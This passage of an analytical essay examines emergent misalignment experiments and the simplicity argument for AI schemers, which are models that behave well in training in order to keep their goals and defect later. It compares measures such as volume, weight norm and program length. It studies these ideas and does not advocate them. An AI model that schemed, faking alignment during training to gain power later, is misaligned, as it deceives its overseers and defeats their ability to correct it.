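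The main experiment of this kind concerns emergent misalignment, which Turner, Soligo and colleagues describe in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from a narrow field can make it misaligned in general. Experts surveyed before the discovery was published didn't expect this.

In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy* (2025), Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked why training on bad medical advice doesn't simply teach a model to give bad medical advice. That narrow solution would fit the training data too. They fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples and tried several ways to keep the damage narrow:

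| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice, diluted 1:12 with good advice in other fields | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, plus a penalty for changed behaviour elsewhere | Up to 65% | 0% |

The penalty was the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original on similar questions from other fields. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. A weak penalty could hide the general solution without removing it. The model then looked narrow but became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the parameters they had added. For their comparison, they therefore used only narrow solutions that stayed narrow under this scaling.

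The added parameters took three forms, all at layer 24. One was a steering vector, a single list of numbers added to the layer's activity. The others were LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, which add the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, rank 1 means 2,000 trainable numbers and rank 32 means 64,000. For each form, the researchers made three comparisons:

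- **Loss against norm.** They scaled each solution up and down and recorded its loss on the medical training data. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its best loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's best.
- **Noise.** They replaced the added parameters x with √(1−ε²)·x + ε·y, where y is random and at right angles to x. With ε = 0.6, for example, this gives 0.8x + 0.6y. The narrow solution got worse faster in all three forms.
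- **Removing the penalty.** They took a narrow solution and continued training without the penalty. It turned into the general solution, both for the steering vector and for the adapters.

We can also use the loss-against-norm result to compare the two solutions at equal loss. Both start from the same loss when nothing is added. As its norm grows, the general solution reaches a lower minimum loss than the narrow one. Where it does so at a smaller norm than the one at which the narrow solution reaches its own minimum, it must have matched the narrow solution's best loss at an even smaller norm.

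### What the experiment measured

Training pushed the narrow solution to satisfy two demands and the general solution only one, so it's not surprising that the general solution had a lower loss on the medical data, or that training drifted back to it once the second demand was removed. Conversely, adding the penalty to a general solution eventually turned it into a narrow one. The differences in norm and in resistance to noise are better evidence, because nothing in the design guaranteed them.

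The norm can also be misleading, because a change with a small norm can have a large effect on the model. The general solution departed about twice as far from the original model's answers as the narrow one did, even on medical questions. Soligo and colleagues suggest that misalignment may lie along a direction that has an unusually strong effect on later layers. Jacot's norm multiplies the size of each parameter by its effect on the output, so it would count that effect and might shrink the gap in norm between the two solutions.

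In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers proposed a reason for the general solution's lower loss. A narrow model needs something like a gate that detects medical questions, and even occasional failures of that gate can raise its average loss a lot. Suppose the general model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, a loss of 1 bit, while the narrow model gives 0.6 when its gate works but 0.001 in the 5 percent of cases when it fails. The narrow model's average loss is then about 1.2 bits, although it does better 95 percent of the time. The researchers hadn't tested this, and a commenter objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions.

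According to another comment, GPT-4o wrote the training answers under a short instruction to be subtly harmful, so the model may have needed only to absorb something like that instruction. A change of personality applies to every input, while a narrow policy has to behave differently depending on the input. On this reading, the experiment compared a style of answering with a conditional version of the same style. The researchers measured the content of answers to questions, which fits this reading. They didn't test whether the model would pursue an outcome over time or around obstacles, so the results show the complexity of a disposition and leave open whether the model had a goal.

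The experiment may not count against schemers, even though a schemer's disposition is also conditional, since it behaves well until it can gain by defecting. The narrow model had to learn its condition from a training penalty, while a schemer could derive its condition from a goal and knowledge of its situation. Testing this would require two models that both plan and behave the same way in training but have different long-term goals.

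Emergent misalignment may also be less stable than the comparison by Soligo and colleagues suggests. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples seemed to erase it almost at once, but that differences in response length largely explained this. With response lengths equalised, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, and the researchers found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. These experiments didn't compare narrow with general solutions, but they show that superficial properties of the data can determine which disposition looks easy to remove. Soligo and colleagues' comparison covers one base model, one layer and one field of advice, and is worth repeating with data matched for length.

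### When the complexity of a goal has a definite value

"The complexity of this goal" refers to a definite quantity only when the person using the phrase has settled five things:

1. **What the goal is.** It can be a component of the network, if replacing that component makes the network competently pursue something else while the rest stays unchanged. Otherwise it is a disposition, and one has to state the behaviour on a range of inputs that includes some where the rival goals lead to different actions.
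2. **What is already there.** The cost is relative to a base, such as a pretrained model with its concepts. General misalignment was cheap to add to a chat model that had apparently already learned a broad representation of it. It might not be cheap from random weights.
3. **The measure.** Bits need a language, and norms need an architecture and a precision. For an adapter, one should take the norm of the product of its two matrices, which rescaling one against the other can't change.
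4. **What happens to the rest.** If one goal needs more planning machinery or different habits, the comparison has to include them.
5. **The minimum.** The value belongs to the cheapest implementation at a given loss, so the cautions about finding the smallest weight norm apply here too.

If no component passes the replacement test in the first step, the remaining steps can still be used to compare dispositions. But calling the disposition with the lower measured complexity a simpler goal would add a claim about the network's mechanism that the measurement doesn't support.

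## Match the measure to the argument about goals

Even if two goals differ in complexity by a definite amount, the difference helps predict what a network will learn only if training responds to it. The simplicity argument for expecting schemers relies on this in its third step:

1. Many different long-term goals would lead a model to behave well in training as a means to power later. Far fewer goals would lead it to behave well for other reasons.
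2. The simplest goal that motivates scheming is therefore probably simpler than the simplest aligned goal.
3. Among models that perform equally well, training favours the simpler one.

Carlsmith illustrates step 2 with an imaginary numbered database of the concepts a model has learned. Suppose the intended goal is stored at location 12,634 and "get reward in this episode" at 35,364. In binary, these addresses take 14 and 16 bits. If a schemer's goal could be any of the first hundred concepts, its address would take at most 7 bits. Carlsmith thinks schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things equal, but that the difference may be quite small.

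There are four ways to defend step 3, and each needs a different measure of simplicity.

| Reason | Premises | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Parameters are scarce. A simpler goal leaves more of them free, and training uses the free ones to lower the loss. | Number of parameters used |
| Random initialization | The simpler solution fills more of the distribution that sets the starting weights. Training finds solutions roughly in proportion to that share. | Volume |
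| Weight decay | The simpler solution reaches the same loss with smaller weights. Decay has enough time to act on the difference. | Smallest weight norm at equal loss |
| Success of short hypotheses | Short hypotheses about the world tend to be right. Networks predict well, so they must prefer short hypotheses, and they apply this preference to goals too. | Kolmogorov complexity |

### How well each reason is supported

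**Spare capacity** affects the loss, which training certainly responds to. The argument is plausible in outline because larger networks usually reach a lower loss, but a few parameters have a tiny effect. If doubling the size of a trillion-parameter network cut its loss by 5 percent, freeing 50 parameters would cut it by about four parts in a trillion. If the schemer needed 51 extra parameters to work out when to defect, it would have no advantage. There is also no agreed way to count the parameters that a goal uses.

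**Random initialization** could favour a goal that doesn't lower the loss at all. The evidence that training samples by volume comes mostly from small networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that training real networks probably doesn't sample exactly as a Bayesian learner would. They consider it more realistic that training reaches each low-loss region with a probability proportional to its volume, but may favour some points inside the region. They also suggest that adaptive methods such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, partly undo the architecture's preference for simple functions. If so, volume is a worse guide to language models, since developers usually train them with such methods.

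Even if training sampled networks exactly in proportion to their volume in parameter space, someone would still have to show that schemers occupy more volume than other models. Showing that schemers have a short program isn't enough, because the coding bound for networks gives only an upper limit on volume. Carlsmith also suspects that the bound is nearly trivial, since any distribution over parameters allows short codes for the functions it makes probable. He finds the seven-bit experiments more informative because they measured complexity independently.

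**Weight decay** has the most direct link to training, because the penalty is part of what training minimises. The weak premise is that a schemer can get by with smaller weights. Musat's theorem relates the weight norm to program length only for looped networks and very long programs. The emergent misalignment experiments measured norms, but they compared two styles of answering rather than two goals.

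Steady pressure towards simplicity may also weaken the motive for scheming. A schemer is usually thought to behave well in training partly to keep training from changing its goal. Carlsmith points out that if SGD would keep simplifying that goal anyway, good behaviour wouldn't protect it, and the model would have less reason to scheme. For simplicity to favour scheming in this way, the pressure would have to be strong enough to select the schemer's goal and then stop acting on it.

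**The success of short hypotheses** is the weakest of the four reasons. In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger argues that if Occam's razor is true, a learner predicts well exactly to the extent that it approximates a preference for simplicity, so larger networks, which predict better, must approximate that preference more closely. But good predictions show only that a learner's bias matches the data. A preference for smooth functions or small circuits would match much of the same data as a preference for short programs.

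Carlsmith adds that the explanation doesn't carry over to goals. A learner that prefers short theories of planetary motion does well because the true theory is short. Unless some form of moral realism holds, there is no true goal for a network to discover, so a preference for short goals wouldn't improve its predictions. The preference would have to be a side effect, as when someone who thinks no morality is objectively correct still prefers a simple one. An argument that relies on this side effect needs a mechanism for it. If the mechanism is that simple goals take up more volume in parameter space or need smaller weights, the argument should use volume or norm directly.

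Selection by program length alone would also favour goals unrelated to training. If "maximise hydrogen" were the long-term goal with the shortest program for a model that understands physics, training on gold coins should produce a schemer with that goal, even if hydrogen never mattered in training. Carlsmith doubts this, and notes that in most stories about schemers, their goals are related to their training, such as collecting gold things forever. But if relevance in training makes a goal simpler, it also helps the intended goal, which is highly relevant.

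### What 50 bits are worth

Carlsmith's upper estimate of 50 bits for the schemer's advantage comes from a short calculation:

1. Suppose a model has 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, that could serve as goals.
2. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own address, so the average address in an efficient code takes at most 50 bits.
3. Assume that the simplest goal that leads a non-schemer to earn full reward has an address of average length. Even if the schemer's goal took no bits at all, it would save at most 50.
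4. Allow one parameter per bit. The aligned goal then takes at most 50 more parameters, one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

The first three steps concern the length of an address. Step 4 converts bits into parameters at a rate that Carlsmith assumes. To justify that rate, we would need to know how much information training actually stores in each parameter that points to a goal.

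At 16 bits per weight, four parameters could hold the whole 50-bit difference. In Musat's construction, a network that stores a trillion-bit program holds about 40 bits per non-zero weight, so 50 extra bits would take little more than one extra weight. If training stored the address wastefully, at a hundred parameters per bit, it would take 5,000. All these numbers are negligible next to a trillion, so Carlsmith's conclusion about spare capacity doesn't depend much on how many bits each parameter stores.

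This conclusion depends on spare capacity being the reason. Suppose instead that the 50 bits measure volume in parameter space. Each bit halves the aligned goal's share of that space, so the goal is 2^50 (about a million billion) times less probable before training. Making the network larger doesn't reduce this ratio. If training sampled models in proportion to their volume, and both models fitted the data equally well, it would almost never produce the aligned one.

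This reading also requires converting the length of an address into a share of parameter space. The factor of 2^50 would hold if pointing at the aligned goal required 50 particular weights to have the right sign, while the schemer left those weights free. If each weight instead had to fall within a particular sixteenth of its range, the difference would be 4 bits per weight, or 200 bits. If the network could store the pointer in any of a thousand places, the difference would shrink by about 10 bits. Nobody has measured these quantities for a goal, so the factor of 2^50 is as conditional as the one twenty-billionth.

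| Measure | What 50 extra bits become | Conversion needed | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used | At most 50 parameters | One parameter per bit | A negligible rise in loss |
| Volume | A share 2^50 times smaller | Each bit halves the share | Decisive, if training samples by volume |
| Weight norm | About one more non-zero weight | Musat's limit, which is too coarse for such a small difference | Decisive only if training finds the exact minimum |
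| Kolmogorov complexity | 50 bits in one chosen language | None | None, until some link to training is added |

Measuring volume also makes the number of possible schemers matter. Counting parameters compares one schemer with one aligned model, whereas measuring volume adds up the shares of all schemers. If half of Carlsmith's 2^50 concepts would motivate scheming and all the concepts had 50-bit addresses, schemers would together have half the total probability and a single aligned goal would have 2^-50, even though no scheming goal would be simpler than the aligned one. Schemers' advantage would come entirely from the number of goals that motivate scheming, so step 2 of the simplicity argument would be unnecessary.

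Hubinger makes a similar calculation in the discussion under the essay. Let *l* be the number of bits needed to give a model some long-term goal, *b* the further bits that determine which one, and *a* the bits for the simplest aligned goal. If every choice of the further bits gives a goal that leads to scheming, specifying the whole class of schemers takes only *l* bits. With *l* = 20, *b* = 40 and *a* = 30, the simplest schemer takes 60 bits, twice as many as the aligned goal, but schemers as a class are 2^10, or about 1,000, times more probable.

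One reply is that goals other than the aligned one could also earn full reward without scheming, such as pursuing something that nearly always accompanies reward. Hubinger accepts this. With a thousand such goals at 30 bits each, the two classes would be about equally probable. So the result depends on the counts for both classes, which are guesses.

### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope test the simplicity argument by applying the same reasoning to a question with a known answer, whether trained networks overfit. An overfitted network, which does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, can do something very simple on inputs outside the training set, such as always answering 0. A network that generalises has to produce complicated behaviour on those inputs. By the same reasoning, overfitting is simpler, so SGD should tend to produce overfitted networks. Since networks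 usually generalise, Belrose and Pope conclude that we should reject any argument of this form.

Whether the parody's premise is true depends on the measure. Their essay also mentions an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 four-digit addition problems out of 100 million possible ones, and the network generalised. Measured as functions, the two candidates are far apart:

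- The general solution is `a+b`, which takes 24 bits of Python.
- The overfitted solution has to add the numbers for the 992 training problems and answer 0 for the rest. To do that, it needs a list of which problems were in the training set. If they were chosen at random, the list takes about 17,900 bits.

The overfitted function is simple outside the training set but complicated as a whole, because the program has to store the boundary between the training set and everything else. Carlsmith replied to the parody similarly, saying that it doesn't seem simple to fit the training data and then switch to a very different function. So the premise is false if "simple" means that the whole function has a short program.

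However, the boundary sometimes adds little complexity. If the training set contains only short inputs, a shortcut that works only at those lengths may be simpler than the general rule. The failures of some transformers on longer sums and parities are consistent with this. In such cases, the parody's conclusion is roughly correct.

An argument based on volume needs more evidence, because there are vastly more overfitted functions than general ones, and together they could have more volume even if each had very little. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume around individual trained networks and found that those that generalised badly had smaller regions around them. This shows that an overfitted solution takes more bits to specify, but it doesn't give the total volume of all such solutions. Experiments by Chiang and colleagues (2022), which Scherlis and Belrose describe, provide better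 evidence on the total. The researchers drew random parameters repeatedly until a network fitted the training data. On very simple tasks, these networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Since this method samples by volume, the general solutions must have had a large share of the volume that fits the data.

But in the seven-bit networks with widened starting weights, random draws that fitted the training data tended to be complex, so the parody's prediction is correct for those networks. Whether overfitting has more volume is therefore an empirical question for each architecture and distribution of starting weights, and the same is true of scheming.

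The parody shows that "simpler" doesn't follow from "free to do anything elsewhere". It doesn't refute every simplicity argument for schemers, because a schemer's boundary may add less complexity than the overfitted adder's. The adder needs a list of arbitrary examples, whereas a schemer could work out from its general knowledge whether it can safely defect. Carlsmith notes that the schemer pursues the same goal in training and in deployment, so in one sense it never switches. How much complexity its boundary adds depends on what the rest of the network has already learned and on whether the network has a general reasoner that uses that knowledge.

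### What the measure has to do

**The measure has to cover the whole network, given what the network already knows.** It should count all the complexity added to a shared starting point, including that of any extra reasoning the schemer needs.

The measure also has to include inputs on which the two candidates behave differently. Bushnaq notes that leaving out inputs the network will never receive, such as images above a certain brightness, can lower the volume term in his bound. If someone left out every input on which the schemer would defect, the two models would count as the same solution and have the same volume. Someone who predicts scheming from volume therefore has to say which deployment inputs the calculation covers.

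**The measure has to track what training selects.** Changing a solution's measure while holding its loss fixed should change how often training produces it. There is some evidence of this for volume, from small networks, and for norm, from the norm penalty itself. Among solutions that training does find, Kolmogorov complexity correlates with how often they appear, but hidden parities show that training can miss a short program indefinitely.

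**People have to be able to estimate the measure for both goals.** For Kolmogorov complexity, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* describes a computable stand-in that considers only programs within fixed limits on time and memory. But this gives only an upper bound on each goal's complexity, and two upper bounds don't show which goal is simpler. If the best programs found take 300 and 350 bits, a better search might reverse the order.

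Volume estimates have the opposite problem, since they tend to be too low. Scherlis and Belrose's method is unlikely to overestimate by much, so when two versions of it disagree about a region, the larger estimate is more trustworthy.

For a Pythia language model with 31 million weights, a random draw from the starting distribution has an estimated probability of about one in 10^360,000,000 of landing in the region around the trained network where the predictions stay nearly the same. That probability corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight. To detect a difference of 50 bits between two such networks, the estimates would have to be accurate to about one part in 24 million. The method also starts from a trained network, so comparing a schemer with an aligned model requires having both.

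The weight norm is the easiest of the four to compute. Comparing the smallest changes to one shared model would reduce the error in any of these measures, but no one has yet done this for two models that differ only in their long-term goals.

### The case for Hubinger's and Carlsmith's choices

Hubinger's choice, program length, doesn't depend on an architecture, so it can be applied to future models, whose architectures may differ from current ones. It also gives definite rules for adding up classes of solutions, which Hubinger uses to explain why the counting argument for overfitting fails. Suppose a general solution takes 100 bits, and an overfitted one takes 200 bits plus extra bits that can be chosen freely to set its behavior on new inputs. Random bits produce the general solution 2^100 times more often, however many extra bits there are, because the general program ignores its remaining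 bits, so those can take any value too.

In the discussion, he says that this measure captures some important facts about how networks generalise and is clearly wrong about others, but that most corrections he has considered don't change the conclusion. His talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, limits the simplicity argument to what he calls low path dependence, where training reaches much the same solution whatever happens early on. He leans slightly towards that view, citing grokking and the evidence that SGD resembles random sampling. But he also describes copies of BERT that generalised very differently after being fine-tuned on the same data, which suggests that the path can matter.

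Critics in the discussion reply that gradient descent searches over the parameters of a fixed network, not over programs of different lengths, so a calculation about programs needs a further argument before it applies to networks. Hubinger says he would be happy to count over actual parameters, but thinks nobody understands them well enough to do so. That is a good reason to use program length to explore the argument, but it gives little support for a numerical probability of scheming.

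Carlsmith measures simplicity by the number of parameters used, which doesn't require choosing a programming language. The measure is vague, but this does little harm to his conclusion that the advantage of a simpler goal is small. That conclusion needs only a rough upper limit, and the limit stays small at any plausible number of parameters per bit. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, he says that the extra thinking a schemer has to do seems more important to him than the simplicity of its goal. A parameter count can include both the extra thinking and the goal.

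The drawback is that the number of parameters accounts only for the loss. Carlsmith mentions evidence that random initialization favours simple functions, and says that if it is accurate, SGD would be biased towards simplicity even before optimising for reward. That bias would act through volume, where an advantage of 50 bits is enormous. To show that a simpler goal gives schemers only a small advantage overall, he would also have to show either that their advantage in volume is much smaller than 50 bits or that training of large models doesn't sample by volume.
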